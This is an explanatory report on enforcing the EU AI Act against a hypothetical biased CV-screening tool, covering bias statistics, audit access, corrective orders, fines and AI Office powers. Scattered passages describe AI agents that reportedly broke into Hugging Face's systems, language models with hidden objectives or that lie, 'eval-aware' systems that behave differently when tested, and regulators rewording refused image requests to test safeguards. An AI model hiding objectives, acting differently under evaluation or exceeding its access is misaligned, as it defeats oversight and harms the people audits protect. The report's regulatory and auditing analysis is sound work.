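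z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(p × (1 − p) × 2/n)

By convention, statisticians treat a z above about 1.96 as unlikely to be chance. Here *p* is 0.175.

| Applicants in each group | Passed, under fifty | Passed, over fifty | Typical chance variation in the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 30 | 3.8 percentage points | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 1.2 percentage points | 4.2 |

A tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five with 200 applicants in each group, and about one time in 30,000 with 2,000 in each.

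The small sample doesn't show that the tool is unbiased either. It is compatible with anything from a 12-point gap against older applicants to a 2-point gap in their favour, so a provider that reports "no statistically significant difference" from 200 applicants has shown very little. A tester needs about 900 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

Numbers like these are hard to reach for small groups. If 5% of a customer's 4,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, the minority sample is 200. An authority can combine records from many customers if they used the same version of the tool and comparable cut-offs. It can also submit any number of invented CVs, although the results may not hold for real ones.

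A high z shows that a gap is real, but not that it is large or unlawful. With 200,000 applicants in each group, a gap of half a percentage point would give the same z of 4.2. The authority would still have to judge whether half a point is "acceptable" under Article 9.

### Which rates have to be equal

So far the comparison has used pass rates. The company could object that pass rates don't account for who is suitable, and that a fair tool should have the same error rates in every group. But there are several kinds of error, and a tool often can't equalise them all, so the company would still have to choose which to equalise.

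For example, a company might use a tool to screen two groups of 2,000 job applicants, where 30% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable. The company has tuned the tool to have the same precision and miss rate for both groups. Its precision is 0.8, so four in five of those who pass are suitable. Its miss rate is 0.3, so it rejects three in ten suitable applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
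| Suitable applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Suitable applicants who pass (70%) | 420 | 280 |
| Everyone who passes, given precision of 0.8 | 525 | 350 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 105 | 70 |
| All unsuitable applicants | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate: share of unsuitable applicants who pass | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| Pass rate | 26.3% | 17.5% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is much more likely to get through than an unsuitable one from group B. Nobody designed this difference. It follows from the other figures, because the false-positive rate equals

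(suitable share / unsuitable share) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × (1 − miss rate)

The false-positive rate is (0.3/0.7) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.7, or 7.5%, for group A and (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.7, or 4.4%, for group B. If the groups have equal precision and miss rates but the shares of suitable people differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the tool makes no false positives.

The company could equalise a different measure, but this would lower precision in group B. To give both groups a false-positive rate of 7.5% with the same miss rate, it would have to pass 120 unsuitable applicants from group B instead of 70. Precision in group B would fall to 0.7, and recruiters might learn to trust that group's applicants less. To give both groups the same pass rate of 26.3%, it would have to pass 525 people from group B, which has only 400 suitable applicants, so precision could reach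 only 0.76 even if the tool found all of them.

The AI Act doesn't specify which measure must be equal. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, providers must look for bias that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. They choose the measure and record their reasons, so the German company can pick the comparison that makes its tool look best. An equality body or a court may take a different view under discrimination law, which has its own tests.

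The calculation also depends on knowing who is suitable. In the company's data, "suitable" means that an employer hired the person. If employers undervalued applicants from group B, the true shares might be equal, and the 20% would result from discrimination. A tool could then pass every error-rate test and still repeat the employers' bias. To check for this, the authority would need evidence from outside the hiring records, such as later performance reviews. But those reviews exist only for people who got the job, and they may carry the same bias.

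The well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, followed this pattern. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica audited the tool and found racial disparities by comparing error rates. The company behind the tool and some academics rejected the finding. The paper blames such disputes largely on auditors' poor access. Better access would establish the error rates, but the arithmetic above suggests that people with all the data could still disagree about which rate matters.

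### What auditors learn from queries, documents, data and weights

Researchers usually sort an auditor's access into types, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing (2026)* describes three. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With *white-box* access, it can also inspect the model's weights and intermediate calculations. *Outside-the-box* access covers code, documentation, data and internal test results.

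*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access (2026)* describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator that arrives after an incident and needs the company's cooperation to get deeper access. Market surveillance authorities are in a better position under the AI Act because they can demand documents and data. Recent experiments give some indication of how useful each kind of access is.

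Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage. The auditor had the simple task of estimating how much results differed between groups, using either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. When the auditor worked from individual records, common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing details from the records or anonymising them, could greatly increase its errors.

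An authority checking the CV tool has reason to be careful with anonymised data. If the company puts ages in broad bands and removes rare job titles, the authority could unknowingly miscalculate the gap between groups. Synthetic data, which imitate the real records statistically, carry a related risk because they can lose unusual cases, which are more likely to involve members of minorities. A summary table of right and wrong decisions for each group reveals little about any one applicant and stays useful even if the company adds a little random noise. But the authority then has to trust the company's choice of groups and its definition of "suitable".

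*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares model access with an auditor's other needs, data and computing power. In each of three tasks, a small neural network acted as the auditor. The researchers varied how far into the audited model this network could see, how many of the model's answers it received and how large the network was.

| Task | Models under audit | Answers available to the auditor | What helped most |
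|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small models trained on artificial data | 4 to 100 per estimate | More data and computing power |
| Detect when a developer swaps in the answer to a different question | 1,500 small models | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | A first look at the hidden layers, with modest gains from data and computing power |

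For the first task, the researchers deliberately trained models with gaps of different sizes, so they knew the right answer. They found that an auditor can to some extent make up for having less of one resource by using more of another, such as more data in place of access. When the auditor had to catch kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, more access to the model sometimes didn't improve its results, but more computing power still did.

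The models in the first task had only five inputs, far fewer than a CV contains, and the auditor had learned from hundreds of models with known gaps, which no authority has for hiring tools. The exact trade-offs therefore won't apply to these tools. But the result suggests that an authority that suspects age bias should first obtain more applications and run more tests, rather than start by demanding model weights. If it suspects that the company is faking the tool's answers, the internals become much more important, and this suspicion would also help justify a request for source code as a last resort.

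Queries are less useful for revealing a model's objective. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. The German company has to state its tool's objective in the documentation, which helps if the statement is true and complete. But a recruitment product built on a large language model could also have picked up tendencies in training that its provider did not intend and so did not document.

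Access to internals also produces evidence that is hard to interpret. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports (2026)* tests reports that draw on the internals of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, across 60 cases. It does not claim that access to internals improves audits in general. One control pairs each case with internal evidence from the wrong case, to check whether the evidence is relevant or only looks technical. An authority could likewise fill a decision with diagrams of a model's inner workings that don't support its conclusion.

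### When a test gives the wrong answer

A provider can influence a finding without falsifying anything, because it decides which groups to compare, which customers' data to use and which version to test. The German company could report accurate numbers from tests on applications for office jobs, where the gap between women and men is small, but sell its tool mainly to logistics firms. An authority can detect this if it thinks to compare the test data with the customers' real applicants.

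A vague statement of purpose makes the problem worse, because Articles 9 and 14 both refer to the system's intended purpose. If the company describes its purpose as "supporting recruiters in finding talent", almost no result could show that the tool fails at it. Ferrario recommends that providers report the intended purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test. The CV tool's purpose, for example, might be "rank applicants for warehouse jobs by the likelihood that they will still be employed after one year". He also recommends standardised reports that would let an authority compare versions and decide whether a test of one is evidence about another.

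A provider could even manipulate the test itself. If the authority queries the tool through the provider's servers, the provider could recognise the authority's account and return adjusted scores. This resembles the swapped answers in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where data about the model's internals mattered most. Such manipulation is much harder if the authority buys the tool under a false identity.

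Some AI systems may change their behaviour under test without any instruction from the provider. Goyal and colleagues point to models that are becoming "eval-aware", meaning they can recognise an evaluation. A simple scoring model like the German company's cannot do this. A recruitment agent built on a large language model might notice that it is reading 3,000 CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and treat them more evenly than real ones. Using realistic test CVs reduces the risk, and so does checking records of real decisions, because the system made those before anyone was testing it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild (2026)* notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

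A system can also change after the test. Nannini and colleagues examine AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Their examples include agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections. Some agents adjust to feedback or build up a memory, so their behaviour drifts. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

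If that is right, authorities could identify unusually clearly which choice was wrong. If a recruitment agent's behaviour drifted, they would only have to prove that its provider can't show what the agent now does, not that the agent discriminates. But this is the researchers' reading of the Act, and a provider would argue that regular retesting is enough.

### Does supervision check the paperwork or the design?

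Critics argue that under a system like the AI Act's, officials mostly check documents written by the provider. An official with many files to read looks for what is easy to find, such as a risk assessment, a bias test or a signature. Providers learn what officials look for and put their effort there, and the tool itself may hardly change.

Burnat and Davidson collect research that supports this view. Companies' internal accountability practices, for instance, tend to be shaped more by what companies can demonstrate to outsiders than by what reduces harm. Standard summaries of a model's properties are only as reliable as the information vendors supply. Audits often cover only the data and metrics that the company agreed to. Studies of corporate responsibility describe the same incentive problem, in which a firm can earn rewards for visible signs of good behaviour without behaving well.

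In their formal model's illustrative example, the best level of effort is 0.60. If customers are so locked in that they stop monitoring, and there are no independent audits, the vendor's effort falls to 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. The 0.2 is the minimum openness the vendor must offer in order to sell.

The same formula also supports the critics' opponents. If the required openness doubles to 0.4, the vendor's effort rises to about 0.33, because more openness makes it easier to prove harm and penalise it. Disclosure duties therefore reduce harm even in a model built to explain box-ticking, although effort in this case reaches only about half the best level. The model covers only openness that produces usable evidence, so a longer file that reveals nothing new would not have this effect.

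Defenders of the Act can also point to Article 11, which, as amended in 2026, requires technical documentation to demonstrate compliance and to give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". The documentation also commits the provider to statements that an authority can check against the data and the tool. If the provider reports a gap of six points and the authority finds a gap of eleven, the case is about the tool's design as well as the paperwork. If the documentation contains no comparison by age, the authority can run one. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which may give the authority less to check.

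An authority's legal powers also affect how well it can judge design choices. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A market surveillance authority doesn't have to accept such terms. Because the critics' evidence comes largely from audits in which companies could set the conditions, it probably overstates the problem for an authority that uses its powers, though it is fairly accurate for one that only reads files.

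The defence is convincing on whether an authority can see design choices and test their effects, but weaker on the law's open wording. The first successful cases will probably concern missing tests, false figures and thresholds changed after the results came in, because an authority can prove these without defining "acceptable". Perversely, a company that carefully measures a six-point gap and clearly explains why it accepted it may be safer from enforcement than one with a two-point gap and disorganised documentation.

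Authorities can narrow this problem by comparing products. If nine of the ten CV-ranking tools in a sweep have gaps below two points at similar accuracy, and the tenth has a larger gap, its provider would find it hard to argue that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible. The Act's recitals also tie accuracy to the general state of the art, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, so competitors' results are relevant. However, the authority must measure all ten tools in the same way, and the comparison fails if the whole industry trains on the same biased hiring decisions.

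### A ban that names design, training and architecture

For one kind of system, the European Parliament and Council wrote a rule that deals with design directly. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It can also break the ban without intending anything of the kind, if two conditions are met:

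- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this result and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of.

A company that sells a general image generator can't defend itself by pointing to terms of use that forbid undressing people in photographs. If ordinary users can repeatedly get such images, the authority will ask what the company built to prevent this. The recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its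 likelihood.

An official can test much of this from outside. Using photographs of a consenting volunteer, they could try typical requests, reword any the system refuses and record how often the rewording works. Testing for child sexual abuse material is harder, because producing it is normally a crime even in a test. The recitals therefore state that the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate evaluation of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence for such evaluation.

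Article 5(1a) doesn't specify how many successes in 1,000 attempts make a safeguard unreliable, or when a user's changes to an open-source model become a "significant technical modification". The ban is only days old, so no decisions yet show how strictly authorities will read it. An authority still has a much stronger basis for judging a provider's design under this ban than it would with the CV tool, because the law identifies the harmful output, makes the provider responsible for design that foreseeably leads to it and describes the kinds of safeguard to look for.

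Hiring is harder to regulate in this way. Almost everyone agrees that an image generator should never produce the banned material, but a CV tool has to reject most applicants, and people disagree about what makes the selection fair. A rule modelled on Article 5(1a) would need to name a forbidden outcome, such as a gap between groups that exceeds a set limit on a specified measure, and the EU's legislature has avoided choosing one. The legislature could more easily borrow the other half of the approach by listing the groups that providers of hiring tools must compare and the error rates they must report for each group.

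## Corrective orders and fines by national authorities

If the Bundesnetzagentur concludes that the CV tool breaks the AI Act, it can order the German company to change the tool or take it off the market, and can also fine the company. Articles 79 to 83 govern the orders and Article 99 governs the fines; Osborne Clarke reproduces both in their amended form. National authorities can already use these powers against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency duties, but not over a hiring tool's training data or cut-off until December 2027.

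### From evaluation to order

Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. The Act uses the definition of risk in Regulation 2019/1020, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The evaluation covers every requirement that applies to the system, so a complaint about how a system scores women could lead to a finding about logging or cybersecurity. If the authority identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform and cooperate with the national fundamental-rights bodies.

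An authority that finds a breach must, without undue delay, require the company to bring the tool into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. *Withdrawal* stops further supply. *Recall* also applies to customers who already have the tool, who must return it, take it out of service or lose access to it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, though for AI in a regulated product, the sector's own law may set a shorter one. The company must correct every copy it has supplied anywhere in the EU.

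Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the company has a right to be heard before the authority issues an order, and it normally gets at least ten working days to comment. In urgent cases the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

### Provisional measures and the other member states

If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures on its national market, such as a sales ban or a recall. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, describing the breach, the risk and the company's arguments. It must also indicate whether the cause is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the technical requirements, a flawed standard or a breach of the transparency duties.

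| Step | Time limit | If the case concerns a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority evaluates the system | None | None |
| Company comments on the planned order | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases | Same |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days | Same |
| Authority notifies its provisional measures | Without undue delay | Same |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 3 months from receipt of the notification | 30 days |
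| Commission decides, if anyone objected | 6 months from the notification | 60 days |
| Other member states restrict the system, if the measure is justified | Without undue delay | Same |

If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If someone objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides under Article 81. Depending on the decision, either all member states must follow the measure or the member state that imposed it must withdraw it.

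Suppose the Bundesnetzagentur sends the German company its draft findings on 21 August 2028. It could issue the order on 5 September, and the company would have until 26 September to comply. If the authority banned the tool and notified the ban on 2 October, the other authorities could object until early January 2029, and the Commission would have until early April to rule on any objection. The whole process would take more than seven months, not counting the evaluation.

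### Where a cross-border case can stall

The evaluation is the most obvious place, because it has no deadline. A technically difficult case could easily spend a year there.

The company can also delay the process by making a small correction. The authority can take a provisional measure only if the company's correction was inadequate, and the other member states' time limits start only when the authority notifies that measure. If the company lowered the cut-off slightly on the last day and announced that it had solved the problem, the Bundesnetzagentur would have to measure the gap again before it could call the correction inadequate.

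A single objection is enough to bring in the Commission. The Spanish agency AESIA might consider a gap of six percentage points acceptable and object to the German ban. Until the Commission decided, employers in Spain could probably keep buying the tool, because the Bundesnetzagentur can ban sales only in Germany. The company's duty to correct the tool still applies throughout the EU.

Article 81 doesn't specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. A measure is automatically considered justified only if nobody has objected, so after an objection the tool might stay banned in Germany and on sale elsewhere until the Commission decided. A German court could also suspend the ban while it heard the company's appeal, and the Act doesn't specify whether the Commission's six months would keep running. Even a decision in Germany's favour would have little effect in a member state that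 still had no authority to carry it out.

One advantage of an objection is that the Commission would probably have to decide whether the gap was acceptable in order to judge whether the ban was justified. Its decision would guide authorities in all 27 countries. If nobody objects, the other countries apply the ban without anyone at EU level examining the reasoning behind it.

### What an order can demand of a design

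Article 79 requires the authority to order "all appropriate corrective actions" but doesn't list them. The authority could therefore leave the method to the company and check the result, or name a specific change if nothing else would bring the tool into compliance. Leaving the method to the company will usually be safer, because the company knows the tool better and an authority that dictated a change would find it awkward to object if the change failed.

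| Measure | What it would mean for the CV tool | Feasible in 15 working days? |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Recruiters see applicants with lower scores | Yes |
| Added oversight | Recruiters must review a random sample from below the cut-off | Probably |
| Retraining | The company changes the training data or the objective, then repeats its tests | Probably not |
| Withdrawal | The company supplies no new customers | Yes |
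| Recall | Existing customers stop using the tool | Yes, if it runs on the company's servers |

The deadline favours quick changes, which may be superficial. If the company removed the cut-off, recruiters' lists would include every applicant, and the gap in pass rates would disappear. But the scores would not change, so women would still rank lower, and few recruiters read to the end of a long list. Setting a lower cut-off only for women would be just as quick, but it would probably be direct discrimination against men.

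Retraining might address the cause, but the company would have to find better data, test the new model and update the documentation. If the new version counted as a substantial modification, it would also need a new conformity assessment. A sensible authority would probably require a temporary fix or withdrawal within the 15 days and let the company bring back a retrained tool later.

An American case suggests what a large developer can do in that time. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a smaller model that blocked the method the government had cited, and restored worldwide access to the public model on 1 July,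 fewer than 15 working days after the order. But adding a filter for one known weakness is much easier than changing what a model has learned from biased data.

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully set out when it could start again. Articles 79 to 83 also don't specify what tests a retrained CV tool would have to pass before the Bundesnetzagentur lifted its ban, so the authority should set those tests in the order.

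Some systems may have no quick fix. If Nannini and colleagues are right that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements when its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced, an authority could hardly accept a new threshold or an extra warning as a correction. It would have to keep the agent off the market until the provider could show how the agent's behaviour had changed.

### Wrong classifications and missing paperwork

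Article 80 covers systems that the provider has used Article 6(3) to exempt from the high-risk duties. One example is the software that sorts CVs by years of experience, which its provider might describe as preparatory. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the exemption must evaluate the classification, using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet all the high-risk duties.

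The authority also sets the deadline under Article 80, but there is no 15-day maximum. The provider may need more time because it may have no quality management system and little technical documentation. If the provider does not correct the problem, the authority takes provisional measures, and the procedure with the other member states is the same as under Article 79.

Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or chose the wrong classification "in order to circumvent" the requirements. This suggests that a provider that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time should not be fined, although Article 80 doesn't expressly rule out a fine. Motive is hard to prove, so an authority would want internal emails, or a record showing that the provider's lawyers had advised that the software was high-risk. Article 80 doesn't cover a provider that denies that its product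 belongs in Annex III at all, so the authority would have to use Article 79 instead.

Article 83 deals with formal defects. An authority must order the provider to put things right if:

- the CE marking is missing or breaks the rules;
- the declaration of conformity is missing or incorrect;
- the provider hasn't registered the system in the EU database;
- a provider that needs an authorised representative hasn't appointed one;
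- the technical documentation isn't available.

If the defect persists, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or ensure its withdrawal or recall. It doesn't have to show that the system presents a risk, so it could take a hiring tool off the market without testing it on any CVs. But the article applies to documentation only when it is unavailable. If the German company handed over a file that omitted its comparison of women and men, the authority would have to argue under Article 79 that the file was inadequate.

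### A system that complies but still presents a risk

Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system even when the system meets every requirement in the Act. If the authority evaluates the system under Article 79, consults the relevant fundamental-rights body and finds that the system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the provider to take measures so that the system "no longer presents that risk".

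Suppose a future standard on bias allows gaps of up to eight percentage points, and the German company follows it. The Bundesnetzagentur could argue under Article 79 that the standard falls short of the Act's requirements. If the Commission agreed in a decision under Article 81, it would have to start the EU's procedure for objections to standards, which could affect every provider that relied on that standard. Under Article 82, the authority could instead order the company to reduce its tool's six-point gap without challenging the standard.

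Article 82 matters most if courts don't let an authority overrule the provider's judgement that the remaining risk is "acceptable" under Article 9. It may then be the authority's main way to challenge a well-documented but harmful design. If courts do let authorities overrule that judgement, a tool with a serious discrimination problem already breaks Article 9, and authorities rarely need Article 82.

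This power would be most useful against harms that no single requirement describes. If most large employers in a region used the same hiring tool, an applicant it underrated could lose access to nearly every job there, even if the tool's error rates were low and equal between groups. Even if the provider had perfect documentation and representative data, an authority could still argue that shutting someone out of a labour market endangers their fundamental rights, and require the provider to vary its scoring or give applicants a way to have their scores reviewed.

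An order under Article 82 to remove all risk would amount to a ban, because any tool that rejects people carries some risk of rejecting them unfairly. The authority would have to define a specific, unreasonable risk and show that its remedy was proportionate. The company could reply that it had done everything the law required. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified, with no deadline for its review. Article 82 also doesn't cover the competitor's exempt tool from November 2027.

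An authority can legally order a company to correct a design that complies with the Act, but it will probably try only when it has strong test results and the support of an equality body. The company wouldn't owe a fine for the design itself, since it hadn't broken any requirement. If it ignored the order under Article 82, any penalty would depend on national law, because that article does not appear in Article 99's list of fines.

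### Fines

Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

| Infringement | General maximum | German company, €2 billion turnover | Small mid-cap, €120 million turnover | Small firm, €10 million turnover |
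|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Providers' main duties, transparency duties, and duties of deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3.6 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1.2 million | €100,000 |

A bad design choice falls under the second level of fines. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the technical requirements, so unrepresentative training data could cost the German company up to €60 million. The second level doesn't cover some other duties, such as reporting serious incidents under Article 73, so member states have to set those penalties themselves.

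The rule for SMEs makes some headline figures misleading. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine under the new ban on AI-made sexual images as €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. That is correct for large companies, but a small company with a turnover of €1 million and an app that undresses people in photographs would face at most €70,000. For such a company, an order to take the app off the market may matter more than the fine.

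Because the maximum fine for misleading answers is low, a company can expect to pay less by lying. Suppose the German company expects the full €60 million fine if it hands over its real test results. If it sends false ones instead, it pays nothing if the authority believes them and €80 million if the authority finds out. The expected fine for lying is €80 million times the probability of discovery. This is less than €60 million whenever that probability is below 75%, as it would be if the authority rarely checked figures against the data.

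Real fines would rarely follow this calculation, because authorities have to weigh circumstances such as how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what the company gained from it, whether the company acted intentionally and how well it cooperated. A company that reported its own mistake could expect a much lower fine than one that hid it.

Authorities must also consider whether others have already fined the company for the same infringement or activity. The Act doesn't set a combined maximum, so the German company could in theory receive separate fines in Germany, Spain, Italy and Ireland. EU law restricts punishing the same conduct twice when the penalties are criminal in nature. The European Parliament and Council reminded member states of this rule in the recitals on the new bans, since making such images may also be a crime. It is unclear how far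 the rule would prevent several national fines for one CV tool, because each authority could argue that it was punishing the effects in its own country.

Each member state writes its own detailed penalty rules, which can include warnings and other measures besides fines. It also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. In some countries, a court rather than the authority imposes the fine.

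### Appeals

An order must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. The German company would appeal to a German court, and German law would set the deadlines and determine whether the ban applies during the appeal. Article 99 separately requires effective judicial remedies against fines. If the Commission upholds the ban under Article 81, the company could also try to challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

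The company's strongest arguments would require a court to interpret the Act's open-ended terms. The company might argue that a six-point gap is acceptable, that the authority measured it wrongly, or that a warning to recruiters would have been enough.

### What a complaint can achieve

A rejected applicant in Germany can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* describes as the central complaints body for infringements of the Act. If her complaint leads to an order, the hiring tool may treat later applicants more fairly. But she gets no interview or compensation, and the Act gives her no right to make the employer reconsider her application.

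She also has little say in the case, because the authority only has to take her complaint into account. By contrast, when the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU institution, Article 100 requires it to involve any complainants closely. An applicant rejected by the European Parliament's recruitment software could therefore have more influence over a case than one rejected by a private employer's software.

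To get compensation, she would have to sue the employer under discrimination law. Under EU law, once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate. An official finding that the tool ranks women lower could be such a fact. But Articles 79 to 83 don't require national authorities to publish their orders, so she might never learn of the finding.

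Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over infringements of the AI Act, because Article 110 adds the Act to the laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions. This could help people refused loans by a biased credit-scoring system. Job applicants may not count as consumers, so they may have to rely on trade unions and equality bodies. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, compensate for injuries, damaged property and lost data but not for a lost job.

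People depicted in the newly banned images have faster options outside the Act. El Derecho's *En vigor la prohibición europea de generar 'deepfakes' sexuales* (2026) explains that they can report possible crimes and ask for material to be urgently removed from the internet. An order against the provider could stop the app from making more images, but it wouldn't remove those already in circulation.

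### The first national cases

As of early December 2026, no national authority was publicly known to have issued a fine or corrective order under the AI Act, for breaches of either the prohibitions or the transparency duties. Some may have been issued without publicity.

The closest thing to a national case is in Denmark, where the Agency for Digital Government announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, apparently including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The inspections also show that Denmark had a working supervisor for the prohibitions, despite the August press report that it had not appointed one.

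The lack of decisions is unsurprising so soon after the rules took effect. The prohibitions date from February 2025, but de la Torre (2026), in *Europa ya puede multar por estos ocho usos prohibidos*, says their supervision and enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. But El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) says that in Spain, AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The Act's penalty chapter started to apply then, but it leaves the detailed rules to national law, and Spain's law was still a draft in June 2026. A Spanish company fined before that law passed would have a good argument on appeal.

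The more prominent cases are at EU level. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms.

National authorities may well bring their first cases over the marking of AI-generated content, because an official can get the main evidence within minutes by generating a picture and looking for the mark. Since 2 December 2026, generative systems that were on sale before August have also had to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky notes that a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

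## The AI Office's powers over models and the systems built on them

The AI Office supervises both AI systems and general-purpose models, but under separate rules. Articles 75a to 75d of the AI Act govern its supervision of the systems in its exclusive competence, such as a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model. Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 govern its supervision of the models themselves. The AI Office can search a company's offices when supervising such a chatbot, but not when supervising a model. Only the rules on models clearly let it examine a model's weights.

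### Investigating a system

If the German company rebuilt its CV tool on its own language model, the AI Office would take over supervision from the Bundesnetzagentur. A rejected applicant could then complain to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint route for such systems, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

Article 75a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, gives the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation, but it can use its powers earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

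The AI Office can ask for documents, data sets and source code by simple request or by decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request. It must answer a decision, but can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. Either way, it can be fined for a false or misleading answer. Article 75c also allows fines for incomplete answers, without distinguishing between requests and decisions, so a company that receives a simple request would be wise to answer it fully or not at all. The last-resort conditions for source code apply to the AI Office as they do to national authorities.

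The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system. An explanation may reveal more about a design choice than more documents would. If the German company's file records only that its cut-off "balanced quality and diversity", the AI Office could make the company explain what it measured and which other cut-offs it rejected. Regulation 2019/1020 entitles national authorities to information on a product's technical aspects but doesn't mention explanations.

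During an on-site inspection, officials can enter the company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms so that nobody removes evidence overnight. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a court to approve an inspection, the court can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but it can't question whether the investigation is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they couldn't inspect a developer's head office in California.

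The AI Office can ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors. When it finds a breach, it can charge the company the full cost of the work.

### Commitments, orders and daily penalties

A company under investigation can offer commitments. The German company might promise to retrain its tool within six months and have an auditor compare the results for women and men every quarter. If the AI Office accepts, it makes the commitments binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or false information. Commitments may get a tool fixed sooner than a contested decision would, but they leave open whether the original tool broke the law. Other providers therefore still wouldn't know how large a gap between the results for women and men the AI Office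 considers acceptable.

If the company offers no suitable commitments, the AI Office sends it the preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can respond and see the file, except for confidential material and the AI Office's internal documents. The final decision can order changes within a "reasonable period". National authorities can allow at most 15 working days under Article 79, so the AI Office is better placed to order slow repairs, such as retraining. The AI Office must notify the national authority before taking a system off that country's market, but Articles 75a to 75d contain no procedure for other member states to object.

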